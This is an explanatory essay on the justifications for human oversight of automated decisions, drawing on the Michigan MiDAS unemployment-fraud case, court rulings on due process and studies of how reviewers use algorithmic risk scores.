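# Why people should oversee automated decisions: harm reduction, fair procedure and consent

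## Two kinds of reason for putting a person over an automated decision

Human oversight means any arrangement that gives people authority over an automated decision system before, during or after it decides. Such a system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces the score or recommendation on which the decision rests. Lenders, employers, welfare agencies and courts use such software, and legislators have often responded by calling for a person somewhere in the process. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits decisions based solely on automated processing, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act provides for human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk. There is much less agreement about what the person should do. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of developers who offer a "human in the loop" as reassurance, complains that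 the meaning of oversight has been examined too little. Crootof, Kaminski and Price, three law professors, observe in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that policymakers who insist on a person rarely say which job they have in mind.

When a bank refuses a loan because a scoring program gave the application a low score, the applicant (the "decision subject") may say that a person should look at it. She could mean at least four things. She may think her credit file is wrong and want someone to catch the mistake. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, point out that an applicant can tell a loan officer about an error in the file but may have no such opportunity in an automated process. If the file is right, she may want someone to hear why she missed those payments, whatever the bank then decides. She may also want to argue against the refusal before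 someone who can reverse it. Or she may object that the bank let a program judge her without asking her.

A bank could address one of these complaints and ignore the rest. Staff who audit a random sample of refusals each month will find some errors and may well improve the program, but they will never speak to the applicant. A branch manager with no power over the score can listen to her politely but can't correct any mistakes.

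The complaints rest on three justifications for oversight. The harm-reduction justification is the view that a person should oversee automated decisions because and to the extent that this improves outcomes, with fewer wrongful refusals, fewer bad loans and less discrimination. The procedural justification is the view that institutions owe people a certain way of making decisions about them, whatever its effect on outcomes. The consent justification is the view that automated power over people needs their agreement, given individually or as a group. Only harm reduction depends on results, so the three justifications give two kinds of reason. Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, reports a similar division by the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who separates outcome-based worries, such as discriminatory decisions, from process-based ones, such as the failure to give reasons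 and the dehumanising effect of automation.

Either kind of reason can justify contestability, a decision subject's ability to challenge a decision before someone able to change it. Contestability helps accuracy because people know things about themselves that the software has no field for. Barocas and colleagues retell the case of an assessor for a state caregiver programme who recorded no foot problems on a form because the person was an amputee. Anyone with authority to look past the form could have corrected this. Barocas and colleagues also suggest that people who get no chance to correct the record or explain their circumstances may conclude that the institution does not think them worth the trouble. An appeals desk addresses both concerns. If appeals almost stopped succeeding, a bank that ran the desk only for accuracy would have good reason to close it, but respect for the people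 appealing would still be a reason to keep it open.

### Nine jobs for the person in the loop

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a person might play, and stress that some have nothing to do with accuracy or efficiency. Dividing all nine along that line gives roughly this:

| Role | What the person is there to do | Does it aim at better outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix factual errors, fit a general rule to an unusual case, counteract bias | Yes |
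| Resilience | Take over, or stop the system, when it breaks down | Yes |
| Friction | Slow the system, or slow its adoption | Yes, where speed does the harm |
| Accountability | Carry legal or moral responsibility | Sometimes |
| Interface | Pass information between the system and its users | Sometimes |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | No |
| Dignitary | Keep the decision from treating someone as an object | No |
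| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about automation | No |
| Warm body | Keep a job | No |

The two "sometimes" entries need explaining. A doctor who uses advisory software and keeps the final say can fairly be held responsible for the result, and knowing this may make her more careful. But other people are blamed for outcomes they had no power to change, and Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" for such a person. Blaming her can protect the system and the people who designed, bought or deployed it. An interface worker may enter the applicant's circumstances more accurately than the applicant would, or may only read out the refusal.

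Also, not every "no" in the table is a procedural reason. Warm-body roles benefit the worker, and stand-in roles benefit whoever has to show a regulator that something was done. The applicant benefits from a person who gives reasons, and perhaps from one who protects her dignity, though the dignity argument has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, a human presence by itself makes a decision more humane. A clerk who reads the computer's answer aloud would pass that test, so I think it is too easy to be worth much.

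The weaker form requires the person to do something, either to add context the system lacks or to listen to an objection and respond. It is easier to defend, but it makes the human replaceable in principle, since software that did the same things equally well would also satisfy it.

The powers a person needs also depend on their role. According to Crootof and colleagues, someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, someone who gives reasons must understand how the system reached it but need not be able to change it, and a liability sponge need only be present. The right standard for correcting and contesting decisions is therefore meaningful human involvement, which is more than explanation alone requires. It means review by someone with the information, competence, time and authority to decide otherwise. Even such a reviewer may show automation bias, the tendency to follow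 a machine's output when other evidence shows it to be wrong.

None of the nine roles that Crootof and colleagues list for a human in the loop is about consent. They define the human in the loop as an individual involved in one particular decision, and by then somebody has already chosen to use the system. The friction role comes closest, when it slows adoption. A person who objects to using the system at all needs a say before it is adopted.

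### Fair procedure, owed and perceived

*Procedural Justice and Relational Theory* (Meyerson, Mackenzie and MacDermott, 2021) distinguishes two meanings of "procedural justice". Philosophers and lawyers mostly use the term for the treatment that institutions owe people when making decisions about them, while psychologists use it for the treatment that people perceive as fair.

Philosophers disagree about what institutions owe people. Ronald Dworkin thought that a bad procedure does no moral harm beyond that of a mistaken decision, so the only reason to insist on a hearing is to guard against error. John Rawls took a related view of criminal trials. Under this instrumental theory, the procedural reason for overseeing automated decisions is a form of harm reduction. Antony Duff and Jeremy Waldron hold instead that a hearing respects the defendant as someone who can reason and explain herself.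 On their view, a court that refuses to hear her does her an injustice even when her guilt is certain and the verdict would be correct without her. The procedural justification needs something like their view, or the relational one that Meyerson and colleagues develop, which ties respect to social standing as well as rational agency.

The psychological work began in the 1970s with John Thibaut and Laurens Walker. They distinguished process control, a party's influence over how evidence and arguments are presented, from decision control, influence over the final outcome. MacCoun recounts in *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (2005) that they described several ways of settling a conflict to American students, leaving out labels such as "judge" and "lawyer". A strong majority judged the adversarial method, in which the parties give up the decision but keep control of their case, to be the fairest.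 Thibaut and Walker gave an instrumental explanation, that people value a voice because it may influence the result.

Allan Lind and Tom Tyler offered a relational explanation. People read their treatment as a sign of their standing in a group, so they take a respectful hearing to mean that they count. A New Jersey experiment in court reform, which MacCoun helped to evaluate, fits this better than the instrumental account. In the 1980s the state sent smaller car-accident suits to compulsory but non-binding arbitration, hoping to clear its trial calendar. Few of these cases had been going to trial anyway, and litigants instead took the hearing in place of private settlement, which fell from 92% of cases to 45%. In surveys, both plaintiffs and defendants rated telling their side of the story above winning or saving costs. The surveys do not rule out the instrumental motive, since people may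 want to tell their story partly because they expect it to help, but that motive alone seems unlikely to explain why they rated it above winning.

Gerald Leventhal proposed a broader set of criteria for a fair procedure. Tyler (1988), in *What Is Procedural Justice?*, sets out six:

- consistency: similar treatment across people and over time
- bias suppression: safeguards against favouritism
- accuracy: decisions of objectively high quality
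- correctability: opportunities to put wrong decisions right
- representation: involvement of the people whom the decision affects
- ethicality: agreement with general standards of fairness and morality

Software can do well on consistency, perhaps better than a group of loan officers. An applicant is most likely to miss having a person involved when it comes to correctability and representation. Only representation overlaps with Thibaut and Walker's two kinds of control. When Tyler interviewed 652 Chicago residents about recent dealings with the police or courts, the chance to present their case, the quality of the decision and the opportunity to correct errors each contributed separately to their judgments of fairness. So when people call a procedure fair, they may partly be praising its accuracy. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) addresses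 this confusion in an experiment on hiring.

Perceived fairness can also be a poor guide. MacCoun warns that because people care so much about voice and respect, an institution can manipulate them by making them feel heard while changing nothing. Koulu similarly fears that oversight of algorithms may become an "empty procedural shell" that excuses automation without protecting anyone's rights.

### Who may decide

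Legitimacy is an entitlement to hold decision-making power. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that the holder has that entitlement, and the belief can be wrong. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, mention Volkswagen and Enron, which both had good reputations until their misconduct came out. Having a person represent an automated system can widen the gap between its perceived and actual legitimacy. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which legal decisions lost perceived legitimacy as AI played a larger part. Putting a person back might restore perceived legitimacy even if that person's explanation were false.

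Stone and Mittelstadt take three questions about power from the philosopher Seth Lazar: who holds it, how they use it, and to what end. Accuracy, fairness and contestability belong under "how". Their central claim is that using power well and for good ends cannot settle who should hold it. Even if you would manage a friend's money far better than she does, with every care for her interests, you have no right to manage it. Some theorists disagree, holding that power is legitimate if it achieves the right ends in a way that no feasible alternative would improve on. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that a moral complaint remains even then.

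The example is persuasive about a friend's money but less so about a bank's, because the bank is lending its own. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that the law may already have made a lender's power legitimate. They object to the new power that automation creates, such as when an outside software firm in effect sets lending policy, or when a system lets the bank decide in a substantially different way. The applicant who says "nobody asked me" has a much stronger case in either situation than if the bank has only put its old rules into code.

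If the bank needs her agreement, that agreement must be informed and voluntary. She cannot consent to a program she does not know about, and her consent means little if every lender available to her uses one. For these reasons, Stone and Mittelstadt think individual consent is suitable only when the stakes are low. For more serious decisions, they favour democratic authorisation, in which people have equal influence over a collective choice. They treat this as an alternative to consent, but the consent justification as defined above covers both, because each makes the right to automate depend on the agreement of the people subject to the decisions.

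### If the machine were as good as the best human

Suppose the scoring program made no more errors than the best loan officer. Which reasons for oversight would remain?

If the program were as accurate as the officer, the harm-reduction argument for oversight would lose its most obvious support, though perhaps not all of it. Suppose each decides 5 applications in 100 wrongly, and only 2 of those errors are on the same applications, so they disagree about 6. An officer who could always tell which decision was right would reduce the errors to 2, while one who picked at random would leave them at 5 on average. A reviewer can therefore still reduce errors, but only if she has some way of knowing when to overrule the program, such as a document it never received. Errors can also fall mostly on one group even when the average is good, and a reviewer might look for those.

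Duff and Waldron's case for a hearing would still hold if hearings stopped preventing mistakes, but Dworkin's would not. The friend's-money argument would also hold, since it grants superior competence from the start. But the warm-body and stand-in roles pass this test too, because they never depended on accuracy, so passing it does not make a reason a good one.

Human review for procedural reasons can also do more harm when the machine is very accurate. If the reviewer has no new information, many of her reversals will be mistakes that hurt someone. Crootof and colleagues call sacrificing accuracy for dignity "debatably worthwhile". Letting the reviewer listen and explain without changing the decision would avoid these mistakes, but the applicant would then lose the power to contest it.

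### When the person acts

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts human involvement by what would happen without it. If the bank cannot issue a refusal until an officer signs it, she is a gate, even if she signs mechanically. If refusals go out unless she stops them, she is a switch. In either role, she may lack the information or authority to act well.

Human oversight can happen at different times. In synchronous oversight, a loan officer can intervene before a decision takes effect. In asynchronous oversight, the officer reviews past decisions and adjusts the system for future applicants. Anticipatory oversight sets limits in advance, such as a rule that the program may never refuse a loan on certain grounds. An individual appeal does not fit neatly into these categories, because it comes after the refusal but aims to change it.

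A monthly audit may prevent more wrongful refusals than appeals would, but it does not help the applicant herself. A human appeal, the right to have a person reconsider an automated decision, helps her only after the program has judged her. If she objects to being judged by a program at all, she needs an opt-out, the right to have the decision made without the automated system from the start.

Four questions show which justification an oversight rule serves: when the person acts, who can invoke or waive the review, how success is measured, and whether the duty to provide a person ends once the machine is accurate enough. An applicant might waive a hearing that exists for her sake, but she can hardly waive a check that also protects other borrowers. Success could be measured by the error rate, the quality of the hearing, or whether people had a real chance to refuse.

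## Michigan's unemployment fraud system and review as protection against error

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let software decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. The state later withdrew most of the software's fraud findings. This is one of the strongest cases for the harm-reduction justification because the software was wrong so often and its mistakes harmed people so badly.

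The agency built the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) when it was short of money. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010 and had failed to collect fraud penalties for over three years. It also wanted to bypass its own staff. A contractor recommended automation because employees saw fraud findings as too punitive and were reluctant to make them, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, a 2020 ruling in one of the later lawsuits.

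### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

Under Michigan law, fraud requires an overpayment that the claimant caused by an intentional and material misrepresentation or omission. MiDAS could not assess intent. It compared the benefits people had received over the previous six years with the wages their employers reported each quarter, and flagged any mismatch. If an employer gave only a quarterly total, the program spread it evenly over 13 weeks. In her partial dissent in the federal appeal *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (Sixth Circuit, 2023), Judge Alice Batchelder gives the example of a woman who draws benefits in January and earns $1,300 in a new job in March. MiDAS would assign $100 of those wages to each week of the quarter, so she would seem to have hidden wages in January.

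The program then sent her a questionnaire that did not mention fraud. It asked whether she had intentionally given false information and why she believed she was entitled to benefits. The second question had eight possible answers, none of which was that she met the conditions. If she chose "I needed the money", which must be true of nearly everyone who claims benefits, MiDAS found fraud, even if she had answered "No" to the first question. It did the same if she answered that someone else had filed or reported for her. Four other answers led to a finding of honest error, and only "Other" took her out of the automatic process.

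Many people never saw the form. MiDAS posted it to online accounts that former claimants had little reason to open, and at most a generic email told them to check. It sent letters to others at their last known address. When letters came back undeliverable, staff did not look for a newer address, and the program kept using the old one. Anyone who did not reply within 10 to 14 days was found guilty by default. US Department of Labor investigators found that most of the fraud cases they examined had arisen this way.

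MiDAS then sent two notices, neither of which referred to the other, and a list of the sums owed. The penalty was generally four times any overpayment of $500 or more, and interest ran at 1% a month. Patti Jo Cahoo, who later sued, was billed $7,095 for benefits and $28,380 in penalties. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS demanded payment and arranged to intercept their tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took part of their wages. Batchelder cites an audit in which over 90% of calls to the number on the notices went unanswered.

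Some employees did take part. An examiner opened Cahoo's case after a former employer claimed she had quit voluntarily. Staff could also make the fraud finding themselves, but they used the same "logic trees" (fixed if-then rules) as the software. An employee who followed those rules was a human in the loop, but the rules gave her no reason to ask what the claimant had intended.

### What the reversal rates measure

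In the state's final review of MiDAS fraud findings, announced in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), 85% of computer-made findings were wrong, compared with 44% of those with human involvement. Summaries usually pair the 44% with a 93% error rate for computer-made findings, but the 93% comes from a separate batch that the agency rechecked in 2016. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts for that batch.

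| Findings reviewed | Number | Share reversed | Reversed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-made, first batch | 22,427 | 93% | 935 |
| Computer-made, final review | 40,195 | 85% | 850 |
| Referred to an investigator, final review | 22,589 | 44% | 440 |

The state reversed about 44,000 of the 62,784 fraud findings in the final review, which excluded cases already settled on appeal. It had also dropped criminal charges against 186 people (WKAR, 2017).

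Each rate is the share of fraud findings that the state later withdrew. It does not measure the proportion of honest claimants MiDAS accused or how much fraud the system missed. A reversal also does not always mean that the claimant owed nothing. The Talent Investment Agency said that in most of the reversed cases people had received benefits they were not entitled to, but without intending fraud, so they owed the state money but not the fraud penalty. Reviewers also overturned every finding that rested only on an unanswered questionnaire. Some of those claimants may have committed fraud, but the agency had not shown it.

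Nobody assigned cases at random to the computer or to an investigator, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The difference between 850 and 440 therefore doesn't show that investigators prevented 410 false accusations in every 1,000. Findings by default probably fell mostly in the computer group, which would raise its reversal rate however good the investigators were. It is also unclear which findings belong in which group. The agency once estimated that only 14.8% of findings might count as "auto-adjudication" in the sense used by one group of plaintiffs, but its final review put 64% in the computer-made group.

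The subtraction could also understate how useful investigators were, because the rates leave out everyone an investigator cleared. Suppose MiDAS finds fraud in 1,000 cases and is right about 150 of them. Investigators then review the same cases, confirm all 150 real frauds and wrongly confirm another 118. Of their 268 findings, 44% are wrong, which matches Michigan's rate, but false accusations have fallen from 850 to 118. The published figures are equally consistent with this example and with investigators who contributed very little but received stronger cases.

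Whichever account is true, 44% is a poor record for human review. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) helps explain this record. By May 2017, the agency had rechecked 14,454 findings in which staff had some involvement and reversed 6,872 of them. In 72% of these reversals, the original finding had relied on averaging wages over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. Automation bias may have contributed, but the simpler explanation is that staff were following agency policy. A reviewer who faithfully applies a bad rule will reproduce the program's mistakes and may add new ones. The risk of new mistakes is one reason Ben Green proposes replacing the individual reviewer with institutional review.

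Another 15% of the reversals, about 1,030 cases, resulted from contact with claimants, who gave the agency new information. In 7.5%, the agency had received the information after its original decision but had not gone back to the case.

### Hearings as a way to prevent mistakes

The US Constitution forbids states to take a person's property without due process of law. Since Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), courts have decided how much process is due largely by asking how many mistakes it would prevent, and at what cost. George Eldridge had lost his Social Security disability benefits after officials considered his medical reports and a questionnaire he had completed. He argued that they owed him a hearing first. The Supreme Court weighed three factors:

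- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of it, and the probable value of additional or different safeguards
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards

Eldridge lost because the Court thought disability decisions rested mainly on medical evidence, which doctors could supply in writing. He could also have a full hearing later, with back pay if he won. The justices expected an earlier hearing to prevent few mistakes and cost a lot.

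The same test gives a very different result for MiDAS. The private interest was large because the state was taking wages and tax refunds from people who had recently been out of work. Carr reports foreclosures, repossessed vehicles and bankruptcies.

The risk of error was very high, and simple safeguards would have reduced it. MiDAS accused Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, of fraud even though he had truthfully reported quitting his job. Nathan Gazza had faxed in a form, but the program could not read the system that stored faxes. *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a Detroit Free Press report republished by Government Technology, describes both cases. Anyone who had checked the complete file could have cleared them. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges, who hear appeals against agency decisions, reversed or modified 41% of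 the unemployment agency's decisions. That figure includes decisions that did not involve fraud, and it overstates what hearings would do for everyone, because people with good cases are more likely to appeal.

The consideration on the government's side was the cost of staff. Batchelder notes that the agency's operating fund grew by $152 million while it used MiDAS, but a state can hardly claim an interest in keeping penalties collected from people who did not commit fraud. Michigan later refunded more than $20.8 million.

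All three factors therefore favour a human check before any penalty, but the argument depends on the error rate. Checking 1,000 findings could prevent 850 false accusations if 850 of the findings are wrong, but only one if a single finding is wrong. At the lower rate, courts would still require notice and some opportunity to respond, but they would have much less reason to require that a person examine every case before a penalty. On this view of due process, most of the duty to provide a reviewer can disappear as the software improves.

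The Supreme Court had required more in Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), a case about welfare payments in New York City. It held that recipients must have a hearing before their payments stop, with notice of the reasons, a chance to speak in person and question opposing witnesses, and an impartial decision-maker who explains the result. Much of Justice William Brennan's reasoning was also about error. Someone who loses welfare by mistake may have nothing to live on during an appeal, and people with little education may be unable to make their case in writing. But Brennan connected public assistance with the nation's commitment to human dignity too, and readers who think a hearing has value in itself have found some support there.

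One of them was the law professor Jerry Mashaw, who objected soon after Mathews that its three factors left dignity out. His objection is similar to Duff and Waldron's view that a hearing respects the person even when it cannot change the verdict. American law gives this view a little recognition. In Carey v. Piphus (1978), the Supreme Court held that pupils suspended without a hearing were entitled to damages even if the suspensions were justified, but to no more than one dollar unless they could prove some further injury, such as distress.

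Danielle Keats Citron, another law professor, criticised the Mathews test on different grounds. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), published five years before MiDAS began, she argued that American law has separate protections for two kinds of government act. An agency must usually consult the public when it makes a general rule, and must give a person notice and a hearing when it decides that person's case. Software can bypass both protections. A programmer who translates a policy into code may change the policy, and the program then applies a version nobody has debated to thousands of people. If the software keeps no record of the facts and rules it used, the agency cannot tell a claimant why she lost. Hearings may not help much either, because the official in charge may trust the computer.

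Citron also thought that courts applying Mathews should not weigh the cost of investigating software against a single claimant's case. One faulty rule can produce thousands of wrong decisions, so finding it helps everyone whose case the program would otherwise have gotten wrong. Michigan's experience supports her argument. Judge Winston Wheaton blamed a MiDAS "glitch" when he dismissed the accusation against Kester in April 2014, and other judges found similar faults that summer. The hearings corrected errors only for the people who reached them, and the program kept making the same errors about others until the agency stopped the automatic findings in August 2015.

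Citron therefore proposed much more than adding a reviewer. She wanted audit trails that record the basis of each decision, public access to the code, regular testing, and hearing officers who explain in writing why they relied on a computer's output. She also wanted people, rather than software, to make decisions that call for judgment. Deciding whether someone meant to deceive the state clearly calls for judgment. An audit trail would also have helped in Michigan, where, according to Batchelder, people who appealed arrived at their hearings without any information about the accusation because the agency's records were inaccessible.

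### What the courts decided

Appealing on time did not protect Grant Bauserman. In December 2014 the agency told him he owed $19,910, and he protested through its website. The following June it took his tax refund before dealing with the evidence he had sent. He sued in September 2015, and three weeks later the agency declared its findings void and then returned his money. Teddy Broe, who joined the lawsuit, had missed the agency's messages because they went to an online account he no longer used.

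Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency lasted more than eight years, and much of the argument was about whether the plaintiffs could sue. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the time limit for suing began on the day the agency first took someone's property. The ruling limited the case to people from whom the agency first collected money on or after March 9, 2015, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022).

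In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices held that people could claim money from the state for violations of their constitutional right to due process. Returning what the agency had taken was not necessarily enough. But the majority assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, and the parties settled before a trial could establish whether they were. In January 2024 a court approved payments totaling $20 million to about 3,000 people, an average of roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees.

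A separate federal case, Zynda v. Arwood, led to the promise of human involvement. In August 2015, four months after the plaintiffs sued, the agency had already stopped automatic fraud findings and given the decisions to trained staff. The Associated Press (2017) reported that a judge then halted collection of the disputed debts, with both sides' agreement, until staff had reviewed each case and sent the claimant a new notice. That week, the governor signed a law banning fraud findings made without human involvement.

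Unlike an appeal, the new check did not depend on a request from the claimant. This mattered a great deal in Michigan because people whom the agency had judged guilty of fraud for not answering a form were also unlikely to have seen the notice explaining how to appeal.

The federal judges who heard the constitutional claims paid little attention to whether a human had made the decision. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a Sixth Circuit panel allowed a due process claim to proceed because the plaintiffs alleged that they had lost benefits without a prior hearing. But by 2023 the evidence showed that the four remaining plaintiffs had all stopped drawing benefits before MiDAS accused them, and that the state had collected the money months or years after sending notices that described a right of appeal. The Sixth Circuit majority ruled that *Goldberg* did not clearly cover this situation,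 so the two supervisors still being sued were immune from damages. It did not decide whether the notices were adequate.

The majority said that it makes no sense to let a program judge a claimant's intent, but that it would have reached the same result if employees had carried out every step. Batchelder thought the injury occurred as soon as MiDAS found someone guilty, before any money changed hands. She wanted a jury to decide whether the plaintiffs had received fair warning and a real chance to respond.

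The district court refused to let Cahoo and her fellow plaintiffs sue on behalf of about 67,000 people, partly because some had received the agency's messages and others had not, which made it difficult to judge notice for the whole group. Cahoo said she never saw the questionnaire, but someone had opened her account 22 times between its arrival and the finding of fraud.

### What a silent, accurate reviewer would have fixed

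MiDAS falsely accused many people of fraud, often failed to notify those it accused, and penalized them before anyone had heard their side. Suppose the agency had employed a reviewer who read every flagged file before any penalty, never contacted the claimant and never made a mistake. She would have prevented all the false accusations and with them most of the harm that Carr describes, so harm reduction would give little reason to ask for more.

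Such a reviewer probably could not exist. Fraud depends on what the claimant intended, which a wage record can seldom establish. The roughly 1,030 reversals that resulted from contact with claimants suggest that a reviewer who never speaks to anyone will get some cases wrong. So even someone who cares only about accuracy has a reason to want claimants to be heard.

If the silent reviewer is always right, her silence does not harm innocent claimants, because they are never accused. But it can harm guilty ones. The final review upheld roughly 18,700 findings. If those were all correct, the silent reviewer would have upheld them too, and some of those claimants would have learned of the debt only when a tax refund failed to arrive. Michelle Davison, a plaintiff in the Cahoo case, found out this way about 18 months after MiDAS ruled against her. At 1% a month, compounded daily, a debt grows by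 about a fifth in that time. Someone who knows about the debt can pay early or prepare for smaller paychecks, so notice reduces harm even when the finding is correct.

The silent reviewer would not have given anyone a hearing. Under the Mathews test, that would hardly matter if the reviewer never made a mistake. It does matter if claimants are owed an answer to what they have to say, or a right to contest the decision before a person, which Uber drivers in Europe have claimed after losing access to their accounts. A claimant who did lie might have ticked "I needed the money" because it was true. MiDAS and the reviewer would both have correctly found her guilty without asking her anything more. To explain herself to someone, she would have had to appeal, which she could do only if the notice reached her within 30 days.

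## Ben Green's proposal to replace the individual reviewer with institutional review

After falsely accusing people of fraud, Michigan banned fraud findings made without human involvement. Many governments make a similar rule a condition of using algorithms in their decisions. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) doubts that such rules protect people. He read 41 laws, guidelines and other documents and found that their drafters had rarely checked whether reviewers can do what the documents require.

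Green uses "human oversight" narrowly, to mean a person's judgment at the moment a program produces a particular decision. His example is a judge deciding whether to follow a risk score. His alternative gives people authority earlier, before an agency adopts the program, so it is still human oversight in the broad sense.

### What the 41 policies ask of a reviewer

Of the 41 documents, 23 are proposed or enacted laws and eight are policy guidance. The other ten concern American risk-assessment tools. Most of these tools estimate whether a defendant will commit another offence or miss a court date, but one, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, predicts whether a child will be placed in care. Green found the documents by searching recent legislation, academic work and the press, so his counts show only roughly how common each approach is.

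| Approach | Documents | What the reviewer must do for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Do more than sign, or spot the error when someone asks for a review |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | Know when to override the program |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Understand the program, feel free to disagree with it, and weigh everything relevant |

The 20 documents that restrict "solely" automated decisions are all laws or bills, and Article 22 of the GDPR is the best known. An agency can avoid such a restriction by having someone sign the program's decisions. Twelve of the 20 also let people ask for human intervention after an automated decision. Green objects that this relies on people the decision has already harmed to ask for help, and many of them don't know about the right or lack the means to use it.

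Agencies and software companies tend to present discretion as a safeguard in the documents that stress it. Allegheny County, for example, responded to fears about its screening tool by pointing out that supervisors can still disregard the score. This is reassuring only if they do so in the right cases.

Seven documents call for "meaningful" input to rule out rubber-stamping, but none defines the term. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* criticizes European law for giving no guidance on judging the quality of a review after the decision. Some regulators suggest looking at how often the reviewer disagrees with the program, and treat constant agreement as a sign that the decision is really automated. This is a poor test on its own, because a perfect reviewer of a program that errs in 2 cases out of 100 would agree with it in the other 98. Green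 says that policymakers who distrust a program enough to want frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it.

### What people do with a score

Green's first finding is that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require. Some of his evidence comes from an experiment he had run with the computer scientist Yiling Chen, reported in *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019). They recruited 554 people online in June 2018 and showed each one profiles of 25 real defendants. Participants estimated how likely each defendant was to miss court or be rearrested if released before trial, and earned more for better estimates. Courts had released all these defendants, so the researchers knew what had happened. About half the participants also saw a statistical model's estimates.

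| | People alone | People shown the score | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (1 is perfect) | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| False positives | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

A false positive is a defendant who committed no violation after release but whom the participant or the model had rated as high risk, with 50% as the cutoff. Accuracy is one minus the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.75, and unaided participants did only slightly better.

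For a court whose judges now work without a score, the 14.8% false positive rate is an improvement of about a sixth. But if a court had been following the score automatically and then put these people in charge of it, its false positives would have risen by almost half. Policies that require oversight are usually presented as protection from the program's errors, but here the people added errors of their own.

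Participants' ratings of the score's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on the cases they saw. The more confident they were in their own estimates, the worse those estimates tended to be. They raised their estimates above the score for 30% of black defendants and 22% of white ones. Green and Chen traced this difference to features such as prior arrests and convictions, which were more common among the black defendants. The score already accounted for arrests and convictions, so participants were in effect counting them twice.

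The participants in the experiment had little basis for overruling the model, because they were laypeople and, apart from race and gender, the profiles contained only the five facts the model had used. Judges know more about a defendant, but their record is not obviously better. After Kentucky made judges consider a risk score in 2011, the score recommended immediate release without money bail for 90% of defendants. The share actually released that way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its old level. Green regards such overrides as harmful. He may be right, but nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so his view depends partly on thinking that courts were already detaining too many people.

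Police officers have made the opposite mistake. In London, officers using live facial recognition thought its matches were correct about three times as often as they were. Automation bias like this can lead a reviewer to follow bad advice, or to miss a problem because the program raised no alert.

Reviewers may also defer selectively. In an older pair of experiments, participants judged teachers using a prediction that contradicted the other evidence, and they showed no automation bias. But in the second experiment they were inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. This pattern, called selective adherence, is worrying because a reviewer who looks independent on average may still accept the program's mistakes about one group.

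An online experiment with 292 people shows why an agency might like having a reviewer even if she makes decisions worse. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked participants to choose between a prediction from an algorithm and one from another participant. Some had to accept the prediction, while others could adjust it. Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time, although the human was equally accurate. Being able to adjust the prediction raised this share by 7 percentage points. But those who could adjust it were less likely to do so when it was least accurate, which made the final decisions worse. Sele and Chugunova add that the balance will vary with the program's reliability and the reviewer's expertise and information.

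Green mentions a study that does not support his view, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova's *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). It evaluated the Allegheny tool and found that child-welfare staff overrode many of the tool's errors. One such case does not overturn his argument, but it suggests that the useful question is when review works.

### When review reduces errors

Suppose a program makes a wrong decision in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *s* of its correct decisions. The uncorrected errors are then e(1 − c) and the new ones are (1 − e)s, which makes the error rate after review:

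e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s

This is lower than *e* only if ec > (1 − e)s. In other words, she has to correct more decisions than she spoils.

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of errors (c) and spoils 5% of correct decisions (s). If the program gets 200 of 1,000 decisions wrong, she corrects 80 and spoils 40, so the error rate falls from 20% to 16%. If the program gets only 50 wrong, she corrects 20 but spoils about 48, so the rate rises from 5% to 7.75%. Her skill is the same in both cases, but in the second there are fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions to spoil. Her review reduces errors only when the program's error rate is above s/(c + s), or about 11%.

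A reviewer who reversed decisions at random would reverse the same share of wrong decisions as of correct ones, so she would help only if the program were wrong more than half the time, as Michigan's fraud findings were. If the program is wrong 5% of the time, a reviewer who catches 40% of its errors must spoil no more than about 2% of its correct decisions to reduce the total number of errors. Telling reviewers to override more often is unlikely to achieve this, because a person who overrides more will usually correct more errors and also spoil more correct decisions, raising both *c* and *s*.

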